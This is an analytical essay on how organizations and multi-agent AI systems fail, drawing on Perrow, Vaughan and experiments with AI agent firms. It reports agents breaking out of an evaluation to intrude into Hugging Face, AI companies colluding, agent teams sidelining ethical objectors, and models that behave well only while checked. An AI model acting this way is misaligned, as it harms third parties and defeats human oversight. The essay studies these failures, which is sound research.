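Ten green and ten blue households live on a street. Each green household stays as long as greens make up some minimum share of the street. The most demanding wants 50 percent, the next 45, and so on down to 5. Blue households accept any mix. Everyone is content until the most tolerant green household moves away for a job and a blue one takes its place. The green share is now 45 percent, so the household that wants 50 leaves, and another blue one moves in. The share falls to 40 percent, so the household that wants 45 leaves too. This continues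 until no green households remain, although the average minimum share they wanted was just over a quarter. If the household that wanted 50 percent had moved for the job instead, nobody else would have left.

The same preferences can therefore produce a mixed street or a segregated one, depending on who happens to leave first. An interviewer could talk to every household and find nobody who wanted an all-blue street. The spread of thresholds and the order of moves explain the outcome, which makes the explanation sociological as well as mathematical.

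Schelling's work shows that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a neighbourhood, but not that they segregated American cities. From the 1930s, federal housing officials rated Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, and many property deeds barred sales to Black buyers. A modeller could add lenders and deed restrictions to the model, but would first have to learn about them from historians.

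### Organizations made of AI agents

Since 2025, AI agents have been capable enough to fill the roles in such models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still behave well when several of them share a job. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organization", a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

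In ten of the tasks the AI is a consulting firm. Shen and colleagues based these on cases in which American federal agencies penalized companies, such as a mortgage lender's settlement over discrimination. The multi-agent organization has managers, specialists and interns, who email one another until a communication director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and has to imagine the discussion. The other two tasks are software projects, a news recommender and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers built a conflict between business and ethics into both by making false stories attract more views on average and making treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

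With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In one consulting task, a bank wants 25 percent more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most lucrative customers include poor households and some minority communities. A single agent refused to help exploit them and proposed a gentler plan, which scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization planned to find such customers through postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, it added paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. Its plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

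Other AI models did the scoring, using a list of principles adapted from the document Anthropic uses to train Claude. On average the single agent led by 2.92 points on the 7-point ethics scale. Refusals counted as perfectly ethical, and excluding them reduced the lead to 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues also paid members of the public to rate 74 proposals without knowing what kind of system had produced them. These raters also gave single agents higher scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organizations on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

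The transcripts suggest how the organizations went wrong. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, did their assigned work. These narrower agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much, because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false first, and nobody caught the mismatch. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the recommendations, compared with 20 percent for the single agent. The code doesn't use the number of views, and its ranking would have made sense as a list of suspicious articles for a moderator to check, so this may have been a mix-up between agents rather than a decision to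 chase views.

### Does the organization or the model explain the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the next version of the model. The table shows how much ethics scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when an organization replaced a single agent.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
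| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In two of the three settings, a better model almost removed the problem on average, though a few of the consulting organizations with Opus 4.5 still produced very unethical proposals about a car plant and an election. In the news task, the new model made single agents and organizations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change.

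Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting firms that varied in size (3 to 16 agents) and structure (hierarchical, flat or randomly connected), and these differences had little effect. Adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered the ethics scores without a matching gain for the business.

Changing the model mattered far more than changing the organization chart, which counts against structure as the explanation for the gap. This supports Christiano and Kosoy's view of the Production Web, that the outcome depends mostly on whether the machines themselves are aligned. But all 90 organizations divided the job among specialists, so the comparison can't show how much that division contributed. The news task is better evidence for Critch's side, because the better model didn't close the gap there.

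The result also doesn't hold for OpenAI's models, where Shen and colleagues found no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or with other agents, and organizations of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. The experiment doesn't cover the several generations of Claude that Anthropic has released since Opus 4.5.

In their introduction, Shen and colleagues mention experiments in which adding review alone failed to close the gap, but they report no results from them. Those results would be useful, because extra review is the first thing most managers would try.

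### Testing a rule on AI companies

A group mostly at the Sapienza University of Rome has gone further and tested an institution. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't rely on training alone to keep agents aligned, and should also design an environment in which obeying the rules is each agent's best choice. Their case for studying institutions draws partly on older agent-centric models. They cite Omohundro's drives and the power-seeking theorem as reasons to expect that training will not be enough.

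Their experiment concerns collusion. Suppose two companies can each sell two products, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity of it on sale. If both companies compete in both markets, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If each takes one market and stays out of the other, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while customers pay 50% more per unit. A company could earn more in the short run by entering its rival's market, so the arrangement lasts only if the companies expect to keep facing each other.

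Earlier research had found that language models running simulated companies learn to divide markets in this way without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, compared three regimes across six pairs of AI-run companies, with 90 runs of each regime. The first regime had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the companies' instructions. The third had a public list of offences and penalties, software that checked market results for evidence of collusion and applied the penalties, and a permanent record of every case.

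With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. With monitoring and penalties, the share fell to 5.6 percent, or 5 runs out of 90. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The software never changed a company's decisions directly, so the drop came from how the companies responded to the rules and penalties.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the monitoring, the penalties and the public record, since the companies got all of them together. It also makes the regulator's job very easy, because nobody lobbies it, cuts its budget or offers its staff better jobs, and the companies can't move abroad. Christiano's story of slow failure includes companies that capture their regulators, which the companies in this comparison had no way to do.

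### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated with each other during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens its case for institutional research with those findings.

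The traits of the individual agents could be the main explanation for the incident. If one agent with the same access would have tried the same thing alone, the number of agents explains the scale of the intrusion but not why it happened. Törnberg instead emphasizes the group, pointing out that the agents divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and adopted goals beyond their assignments, which let them do things that isolated agents probably couldn't have done.

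Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the agents one at a time in a safe copy of the evaluation, then putting different models in the same situation together. If several different models behaved the same way, the situation would be the better explanation under List and Spiekermann's condition. Knowing why about 500 agents did not take part would also help. If agents tended to join once enough others had, Schelling's arithmetic might explain more than any agent's goals do.

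The intrusion wasn't a diffuse failure among the agents, because those who took part were aiming at it. It may have been one among the people at OpenAI, since presumably none of them wanted it. Explaining how the company came to rely on isolation that didn't hold would require studying its staff, deadlines and procedures, which no experiment on the agents could reveal.

### Proposals for more experiments

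Törnberg proposes giving populations of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because two real institutions differ in their members, money and history as well as their rules. He suggests starting with science. Agents in one population might have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, while reviewing is optional in another. The researchers would measure what each population discovers and, separately, whether it stays within the limits people set.

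Törnberg draws on social scientists such as Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, but warns that their findings may not apply to machines. People in Ostrom's communities keep the same identity for life and care about their reputations, whereas an operator can copy an agent, replace it or give it a new name. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that follows several of his principles, but he has not yet reported any results from it.

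Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, had already called for simulations that draw on the social sciences. They imagine AI agents organizing earthquake relief for a charity, two governments and a delivery company. All four organizations want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go to those in greatest need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. A test that checked only whether the aid arrived would miss most of their disagreements.

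### What the models take as given

Each of these models and experiments starts from choices that its author made before anything happened.

| Work | Players | What they want | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in game | Two companies | Fixed payoffs | Nobody |
| Armstrong and colleagues | n teams | To win, with a fixed level of enmity | Nobody |
| Sourbut and colleagues | One machine for each principal | Fixed preferences | Nobody |
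| Schelling's street | Twenty households and their replacements | A fixed minimum share of neighbours | Nobody |
| Shen and colleagues | Agents in assigned roles | Whatever training and instructions produce | The researchers, though agents choose whom to email |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Two AI companies | Profit | The researchers |

The experiment by Shen and colleagues goes a little beyond the models here. The specialists stopped writing to colleagues who raised ethical concerns. They did this on their own, and it changed who had influence over the final proposal. A sociologist would recognize this practice as an informal rule, and none of the equations above could have produced it.

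A modeller can also let the players choose the rules. In the check-in game, both boards would vote for a fine that covers both companies, because it would raise each board's result from 1 to 3. But a board would oppose a fine that covers only its own company, because it would have to keep its check-ins while its rival dropped them, and its result would fall from 1 to 0. The same board could therefore campaign for an international rule and against a national one while its goals stayed the same.

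To get this far, the modeller has to know that the companies operate under different governments. Modelling why those governments don't act together would then require facts about elections, treaties and military rivalry. Each extension explains one assumption by adding several new ones. Sociologists also have to take some things as given, but they usually investigate who makes the rules and where people's aims come from.

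### From AI agents to human institutions

Results about AI agents apply most directly to organizations made of AI agents. Shen and colleagues' consulting firms are small and artificial, but they resemble the automated companies of the Production Web more than they resemble a bank that employs people.

Agents that behave like human office workers may do so for different reasons. An employee who approves a colleague's bad plan may be worried about her job, her bonus or a friendship. An agent has none of these, and Shen and colleagues suggest that it goes along with others partly because its developers trained it to be helpful. They compare the reviewers' behaviour to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will act. The remedies may differ even if the behaviour looks the same. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the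 consulting task, but a bank can't replace its whole staff in this way. It can protect employees who report wrongdoing, though such protection would have little effect on an agent with no job or bonus to lose.

Experiments on AI agents can still show that a particular cause is sufficient, much as Schelling showed that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation. None of the agents in the AI consulting firms was greedy, ambitious or afraid of the boss in any ordinary sense, yet together they produced plans that a single agent would often refuse to write. Dividing a job among agents can apparently be enough to lose an ethical constraint. Researchers could look for this effect in a real bank, where they would also have to work out how much of the damage came from greed and fear.

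## Which social-science methods study such failures, and what have they found?

Sociologists studied how real organizations stop noticing danger long before anyone could build an organization out of AI agents. They have mostly studied accidents, which leave records and witnesses. Accidents are quicker and more visible than the slow failures Christiano and Critch described, but the decisions that lead to them can stretch over years, and often nobody involved wanted the result.

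### Comparing accidents across industries

Charles Perrow, the sociologist on Critch's list of earlier successes, compared accidents in many industries to find what the systems had in common. He started with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted, and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He later summarized his theory in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*.

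Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. According to Perrow, the staff could easily have dealt with any one alone. Together, the four failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen the problem.

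Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. A system is *complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in the first stage can disrupt the second. In a *linear* system, such as an assembly line, faults at different points don't combine in surprising ways. A system is *tightly coupled* if a failure spreads before anyone can contain it, because the steps follow a fixed order, nothing can wait and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class.

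| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam, railway | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly line, post office | University, research company |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have what Perrow calls a *normal accident*, in which small failures combine and defeat the safeguards. "Normal" means that the accident is inherent in the system, not that it happens often. In the purest case nobody does anything seriously wrong, so the failure is diffuse. Trying harder would not be enough to prevent such accidents, so Perrow concludes that society should redesign, shrink or abandon systems of this kind that could kill hundreds of people at once.

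Perrow also described a dilemma over who should be in charge. Failures that spread quickly require central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system, but the operators closest to a surprising failure need to be able to make their own decisions. An organization can hardly do both, and Perrow found that risky organizations tended to centralize too much.

An AI company looks loosely coupled while it is developing a model, because it can usually postpone a release. That may change once thousands of customers connect the model to their payments and servers and let it act faster than anyone can check. Someone using Perrow's method would ask how quickly an operator could disconnect the model and what would keep working afterward. They would also look for shared weaknesses. For example, if a company uses one model both to write software and to review it, a single flaw could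 make both tasks fail.

Critics dispute whether normal accident theory can be tested. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think it can't be. A plant that has run safely for fifty years may still have a normal accident tomorrow, so a clean record never counts against the theory. Whether an accident qualifies as normal also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. They would still teach the theory, because they think society keeps building dangerous technology as if the theory were false.

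Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are poorly defined and that it applies to very few accidents. Perrow largely concedes the second point. He says that the explosion at Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

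He answers the problem of testing by citing a study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants and, he reports, supported the theory. Such a comparison avoids Silvast and Kelman's first problem, that no record can refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually. Records from enough plants could show that complex, tightly coupled plants don't have more accidents than others. The AI industry could run such a test only if companies reported their incidents in a consistent way.

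### Reading the records of one decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed. The night before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had objected that the weather was too cold for the seals, but managers went ahead with the launch. A presidential commission described NASA as under pressure to keep to its schedule and said its managers had broken the agency's own safety rules.

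In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how the evidence changed her mind about NASA, which she had chosen to study as a case of organizational misconduct. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report and found that NASA's staff had followed the rules each time.

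One of them concerned a "launch constraint". Managers had placed this restriction on the boosters in 1985 after serious O-ring damage, and then waived it before every later flight. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and approved an exception. The commission was also shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in charts about the boosters. Vaughan found it in charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

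Vaughan then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 in order. The same sequence recurred. Engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the next flight came back safely. That success became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and later more damage. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written many of the earlier assessments.

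Her explanation of why it continued begins with NASA's budget, which the White House and Congress had cut. NASA's leaders promised frequent flights to keep the rest. Managers and engineers both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary, since nearly all of them had trained as engineers. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

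Layers of review failed to correct the engineers' belief. At the lowest level, staff argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the assessment reached the top, it was two pages long and took ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared without anyone having to hide them. Outside safety inspectors depended on NASA's engineers to tell them what was serious.

Hindsight can distort this kind of research, and Vaughan shows how it misled the commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch. The commission called the seven who opposed the launch to testify and none of those who supported it, which made the decision look like a fight between good engineers and bad managers. It had three months, and its members searched the documents by keyword, so they read memos without their context. To avoid hindsight, Vaughan went through the decisions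 in the order people made them, which took her nearly ten years.

She sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, and only one, Roger Boisjoly, rejected her interpretation. Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The lack of other objections isn't very strong support for her interpretation, because it cleared most of them of misconduct.

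He had a point, because seven of the fifteen engineers resisted that night. NASA's culture therefore did not determine what each person would think. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural risk by asking whether the danger would drop if one agent behaved differently. For that launch it would have, since a single manager could have saved the crew by postponing. But the shuttle would probably have gone on flying with damaged O-rings and eventually launched on another cold morning. Vaughan's method explains the nine years of decisions much better than it explains the final decision to launch.

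### Watching organizations that rarely fail

Perrow and Vaughan both started from accidents. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to avoid them, because they thought researchers could also learn from watching dangerous work go well. Their 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reports on flight operations aboard American aircraft carriers. They considered these operations the most extreme activity they studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency.

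They expected a navy ship to run on formal orders and were surprised by how flexible it was. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy and can enforce obedience in ways no civilian organization can. But according to a summary of the group's findings in APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, decisions in daily work moved down to the lowest level that could carry them out. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people shared control over the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a plane on the deck. Rochlin and colleagues add that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, so the work depended on a network of people who kept in touch.

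Critch suggested that alignment researchers should learn from organizations like these. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the lessons apply well elsewhere, and they first criticize the definition. Roberts had called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. If a plant could in principle explode in any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, it could explode once a day and still meet that standard. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same length of time, and they add that landing on an aircraft carrier is rather dangerous by that measure.

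Their main objection is that the organizations in these studies did not run the complex, tightly coupled systems in which Perrow thought accidents were inevitable. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its exercises in bad weather. La Porte had also written, with Paula Consolini, that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. If the systems are that well understood or that loosely coupled, their safety record supports Perrow's theory.

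*Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original researchers studied units such as an aircraft carrier's flight deck, which may not represent the whole ship, where thousands of people also cook, navigate and look after weapons. An AI company could likewise have an excellent security team and a careless product-launch team.

People who build AI systems don't have nearly complete technical knowledge of them, so the carrier is a poor model for a laboratory as a whole. The sailor's authority is a more useful model because he can stop a landing but can't order one in unsafe conditions. A field researcher at an AI company could watch the week before a release to see whether a junior tester has the same power, and what happens to her after she uses it. The company may lose millions of dollars if it delays a release, and safety is rarely the reason it exists. On a carrier, safe landings are the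 purpose of the work, and a pilot whose landing is aborted makes another pass around the ship.

### Analysing safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, one of the three engineers, is a pioneer of *system safety*, a field of engineering that treats managers, regulators and customers as parts of the system along with the machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies system safety to AI.

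The method starts by distinguishing reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the *Mars Polar Lander*. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its programmers had intended, and switched off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

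An analyst therefore begins with the states that the system must never enter, which Leveson calls *hazards*, and works out which rules would keep it out of them. She then identifies who or what has to enforce each rule. Dobbe lists four things that any such controller needs, whether it is a person or a program:

- a goal that includes the safety rule
- some way of affecting the system
- information about the system's current state
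- an accurate model of how the system behaves

Accidents often happen because the model is wrong. Dobbe gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after going into nosedives. Boeing was under competitive pressure to fit new engines to an old design, and Dobbe writes that the company bypassed certain checks on how the engines would affect the automatic controls. In terms of the four conditions, the pilots had the right goal, but they didn't understand what the automation was doing and couldn't steer the plane out of the dive. Boeing's managers also lacked information about the aircraft because the company had skipped those checks.

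Dobbe blames Boeing's culture, which he contrasts with the aviation industry's reputation for safety, but he gives the case only a few sentences. Vaughan's work suggests caution about a word like "bypassed", because the employees may have knowingly evaded a check, or they may have followed a procedure that classed the change as minor. Only the company's records and staff could show which of these two failures occurred.

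Dobbe criticizes AI safety research, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for concentrating on the model and its objective. Even if researchers removed every measurable bias from a predictive policing model's output, officers who already over-police a neighbourhood would still make more arrests there, and those arrests would become data for the next model. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* makes a related argument about misuse. An email asking someone to open an attachment is harmless if the attachment is a budget and harmful if it is a virus, but a model that only writes the email lacks the information to distinguish the two cases. The essay proposes putting most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

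Neither argument applies to every danger. If a model deceives its developers because of goals it acquired in training, part of the problem is in the model. System safety analysts can include that possibility as one hazard among others, then ask who could detect the deception and what they could do about it.

Dobbe also takes from Leveson the claim that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are trying to cut costs, and that audits, incident investigations and reporting schemes can detect the drift. Such drift resembles the history of the O-rings. But system safety requires someone to write down in advance what must never happen, which Dobbe admits is difficult for AI systems because they are so flexible. The people who draw up the analysis also decide whose losses count, so he wants those at risk to take part in it.

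### Asking which institution supplies the reasons

These methods reveal little about where an organization's ideas of a good decision come from. Sarkar and Faik, who argued that the individual agent had become the field's basic unit, propose studying this with a theory called *institutional logics*. It holds that society contains several large institutions, each with its own standard for justifying what people do. People can justify a decision by share price in a market, by expertise in a profession and by democratic participation in a state. The other institutions are the corporation, the family, religion and the community.

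Sarkar and Faik turn this into a five-part procedure for studying AI alignment:

1. Identify which logics guide a company's decisions, such as whom it hires to rate answers.
2. Determine whether a second logic really constrains the company or only supplies its vocabulary.
3. Ask how the finished system might change a field that has its own standards, such as education.
4. Ask how outside pressure changes the company.
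5. List the harms that could follow.

For the first step, an analyst can interview and observe employees, compare their practices with a standard description of each logic, or count phrases in documents. For example, the phrase "value for money" would indicate a market logic, and "fairness metrics" would indicate a professional one.

The second step is the most useful for judging an AI company's promises. Sarkar and Faik distinguish a *hybrid* logic, in which both standards affect what the organization does, from a *hijacked* one, in which it talks about ethics but decides as it did before. They look at how long the second logic lasts, whether it affects core matters such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the organization has a way to settle conflicts between the two.

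In Sarkar and Faik's only worked example, which is invented, a university buys an AI tutor from a company. They classify the mixture of professional and market logics as a true hybrid, partly because the contract is long. But the university publicly describes the tutor as a complement to human teachers while its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour, which looks more like hijacking. A long contract shows that the purchase will last, but not that teaching standards will limit how the university uses the tutor. If readers can disagree about a one-page example, the method needs the kind of agreement check that Smart and colleagues applied to their classifications. Sarkar and Faik leave real cases to future work, so their framework has not yet produced a finding about an AI company.

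They do cite some field research on AI. Deng and colleagues found that people working on fairness inside companies won cooperation from other teams by attaching their work to existing procedures such as impact assessments. Chen and colleagues used ethnographic data to study how the Chinese state promotes moral values around AI. Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography of the AI safety community is closer to alignment research, but it covers the community's reading habits rather than how a company decides to release a model.

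### A laboratory that keeps relaxing its rule

A hypothetical AI laboratory requires four weeks of outside testing before every release. When a rival announces a launch date, an executive signs an exception that cuts the testing to three weeks. Nothing goes wrong. The next model gets two weeks, and the one after that gets one. By the fifth release, the staff describe one week as the usual period.

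A game theorist would start with what the laboratory gains. Suppose each week it skips brings in $20 million of sales that would otherwise go to the rival, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected damage is $100 million a week. If the laboratory expects to pay only a tenth of that, skipping a week earns it $20 million and costs it $10 million. It will keep the week only if it has to pay more than a fifth of the damage, or if a regulator is certain to fine it more than $10 million for each week it skips.

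With these figures the laboratory should have skipped all four weeks at the first release, so the model doesn't yet explain why the period shrank gradually. The game theorist could add learning, which would give a fair formal sketch of the normalization of deviance. Suppose the staff initially put the risk of an accident at one in ten per release, as if they had seen one accident in ten earlier releases. After five more without an accident, their estimate falls to one in fifteen, and a shorter test looks more reasonable.

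Each clean release is weak evidence about the next one, though the sketch treats it as good evidence. If the true risk stayed at one in ten, five clean releases in a row would still happen 59 percent of the time. Each release also involved a new model and a shorter test. A researcher using Vaughan's method would investigate why the staff treated these releases as comparable. They would start from the first exception and work forward, asking who proposed it, what they called it, whether the testers agreed, and when the staff began calling the "exception" the "usual period".

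| | Game-theoretic model | Vaughan's method |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the laboratory gain by shortening the test, given what its rivals do? | How did the staff come to regard a shorter test as safe? |
| Records needed | Sales forecasts, rivals' launch dates, contracts, estimates of damage and of the chance of a fine | Exception forms, drafts of test reports, messages, slides shown to executives, interviews with supporters and opponents |
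| Evidence against the explanation | Exceptions continue after rivals slow down or penalties rise | Messages show that the staff thought the release was unsafe and concealed it |

The two explanations lead to different policies. Suppose the staff have come to believe that each skipped week adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. They would expect $10 million of damage, so the laboratory would skip the week even if the law made it pay for all the damage. Liability works poorly when people don't expect an accident, but a fine for each skipped week would still work because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about accidents.

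The fine could also fail if the laboratory's rule allows an executive to sign exceptions, because a signed exception doesn't break the rule. In the three NASA cases Vaughan checked, a regulator who punished only violations would have had nothing to punish. The laboratory's regulator would have to set its own minimum testing period or read the exceptions.

Competition may well have started the process and habit continued it, and Vaughan's account of NASA includes both budget pressure and shared beliefs. In practice, the two methods differ in the access they require. A game theorist can do a lot with public launch dates and rough estimates. Vaughan could read NASA's internal papers because a presidential commission had the power to demand them and then placed them in the National Archives. A private laboratory's messages and exception forms normally stay private, and researchers would learn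 little from its press releases about which of the testers' findings were left out of the executives' slides.

### Few accidents and no close precedent

A researcher who obtained the exception forms would still have to decide which ones mattered. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, for a little over 4,000 parts whose failure could have destroyed it or required a backup to save it. After an accident, a waiver for the part that failed looks like a missed warning, but beforehand it was one of thousands, almost all of them for parts that worked.

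Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations in general. If investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that exploded, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both and didn't explode. One remedy is to study near misses. After the disaster at Bhopal, which killed at least 4,000 people, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because of such things as the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found that they fitted normal accident theory better than the work on high reliability. The equivalent for AI would be to compare model releases that followed a relaxed rule with those that didn't, including all the uneventful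 ones.

More cases would help less with prediction. Before 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together. Engineers repaired many of them in advance, and the failures that still occurred stayed isolated. Perrow admits that the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than many had thought. Researchers can use his theory to identify systems worth worrying about, but not to predict when a system will fail or how likely it is to fail. Vaughan's theory has the same limit, and a company that has relaxed a rule five times may never have an accident.

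Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can often prepare for failures without forecasting them. A ship can carry lifeboats, for example, even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. A company could similarly keep the staff and equipment to run its payments without AI agents. But this approach works best for sudden failures. In Christiano's slow story, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that a failure is happening, and in Critch's story, companies that pay for spare human staff lose business to companies that don't.

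A more basic difficulty is that no study of shuttles, ships or power stations includes a component that behaves well specifically while people are checking it, as Christiano's influence-seeking systems would. Research on NASA should still apply reasonably well to the companies that build AI, since their employees also have deadlines, bosses and rivals, and summarize long reports for busy executives. It will apply less well as AI agents take over the testing and summarizing, because Vaughan's explanation relies on how engineers train and whom they work for.

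## Does the theory of gradual disempowerment explain society sociologically?

Vaughan worked from records of past decisions, but researchers who study gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society, have to reason about institutions that don't exist yet. Their theory concerns society as a whole rather than a single machine, so it looks like the kind of explanation that critics of alignment research wanted.

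### Why do institutions serve people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest statement of the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. They think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

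AI could remove institutions' need for people by doing their work. People would then find it harder to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. The damage would spread, because a company that grows richer by automating can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and might be unable to feed themselves.

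The need for people restrains those in power. For example, a government that collects $100 billion a year might consider a crackdown that would drive skilled workers abroad and cut the country's total wages by a fifth. If $90 billion of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, the crackdown costs it $18 billion a year. If $90 billion comes from taxes on AI companies and only $10 billion from taxes on wages, the crackdown costs it $2 billion a year. The government may feel the same about its citizens in both cases, but it loses much less revenue by mistreating them in the second.

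In the milder version of the theory, people live well but decide very little. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The economy could grow quickly in either case, which would make the loss hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and every one follows its instructions, which puts them closer to Critch than to Christiano.

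### What evidence supports each step?

Kulveit and colleagues argue informally from cause to effect. They offer no formal model apart from one simplified graph, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. They collected no data of their own and rely on statistics, historical examples and other people's research.

"Gradual Disempowerment" reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and that around 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. These figures show that the economy depends on people's work and spending, but not that it serves people because of this dependence. The claim that AI will replace people is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too. Companies that insist on close human oversight would then lose business to faster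 rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers more dependent on AI.

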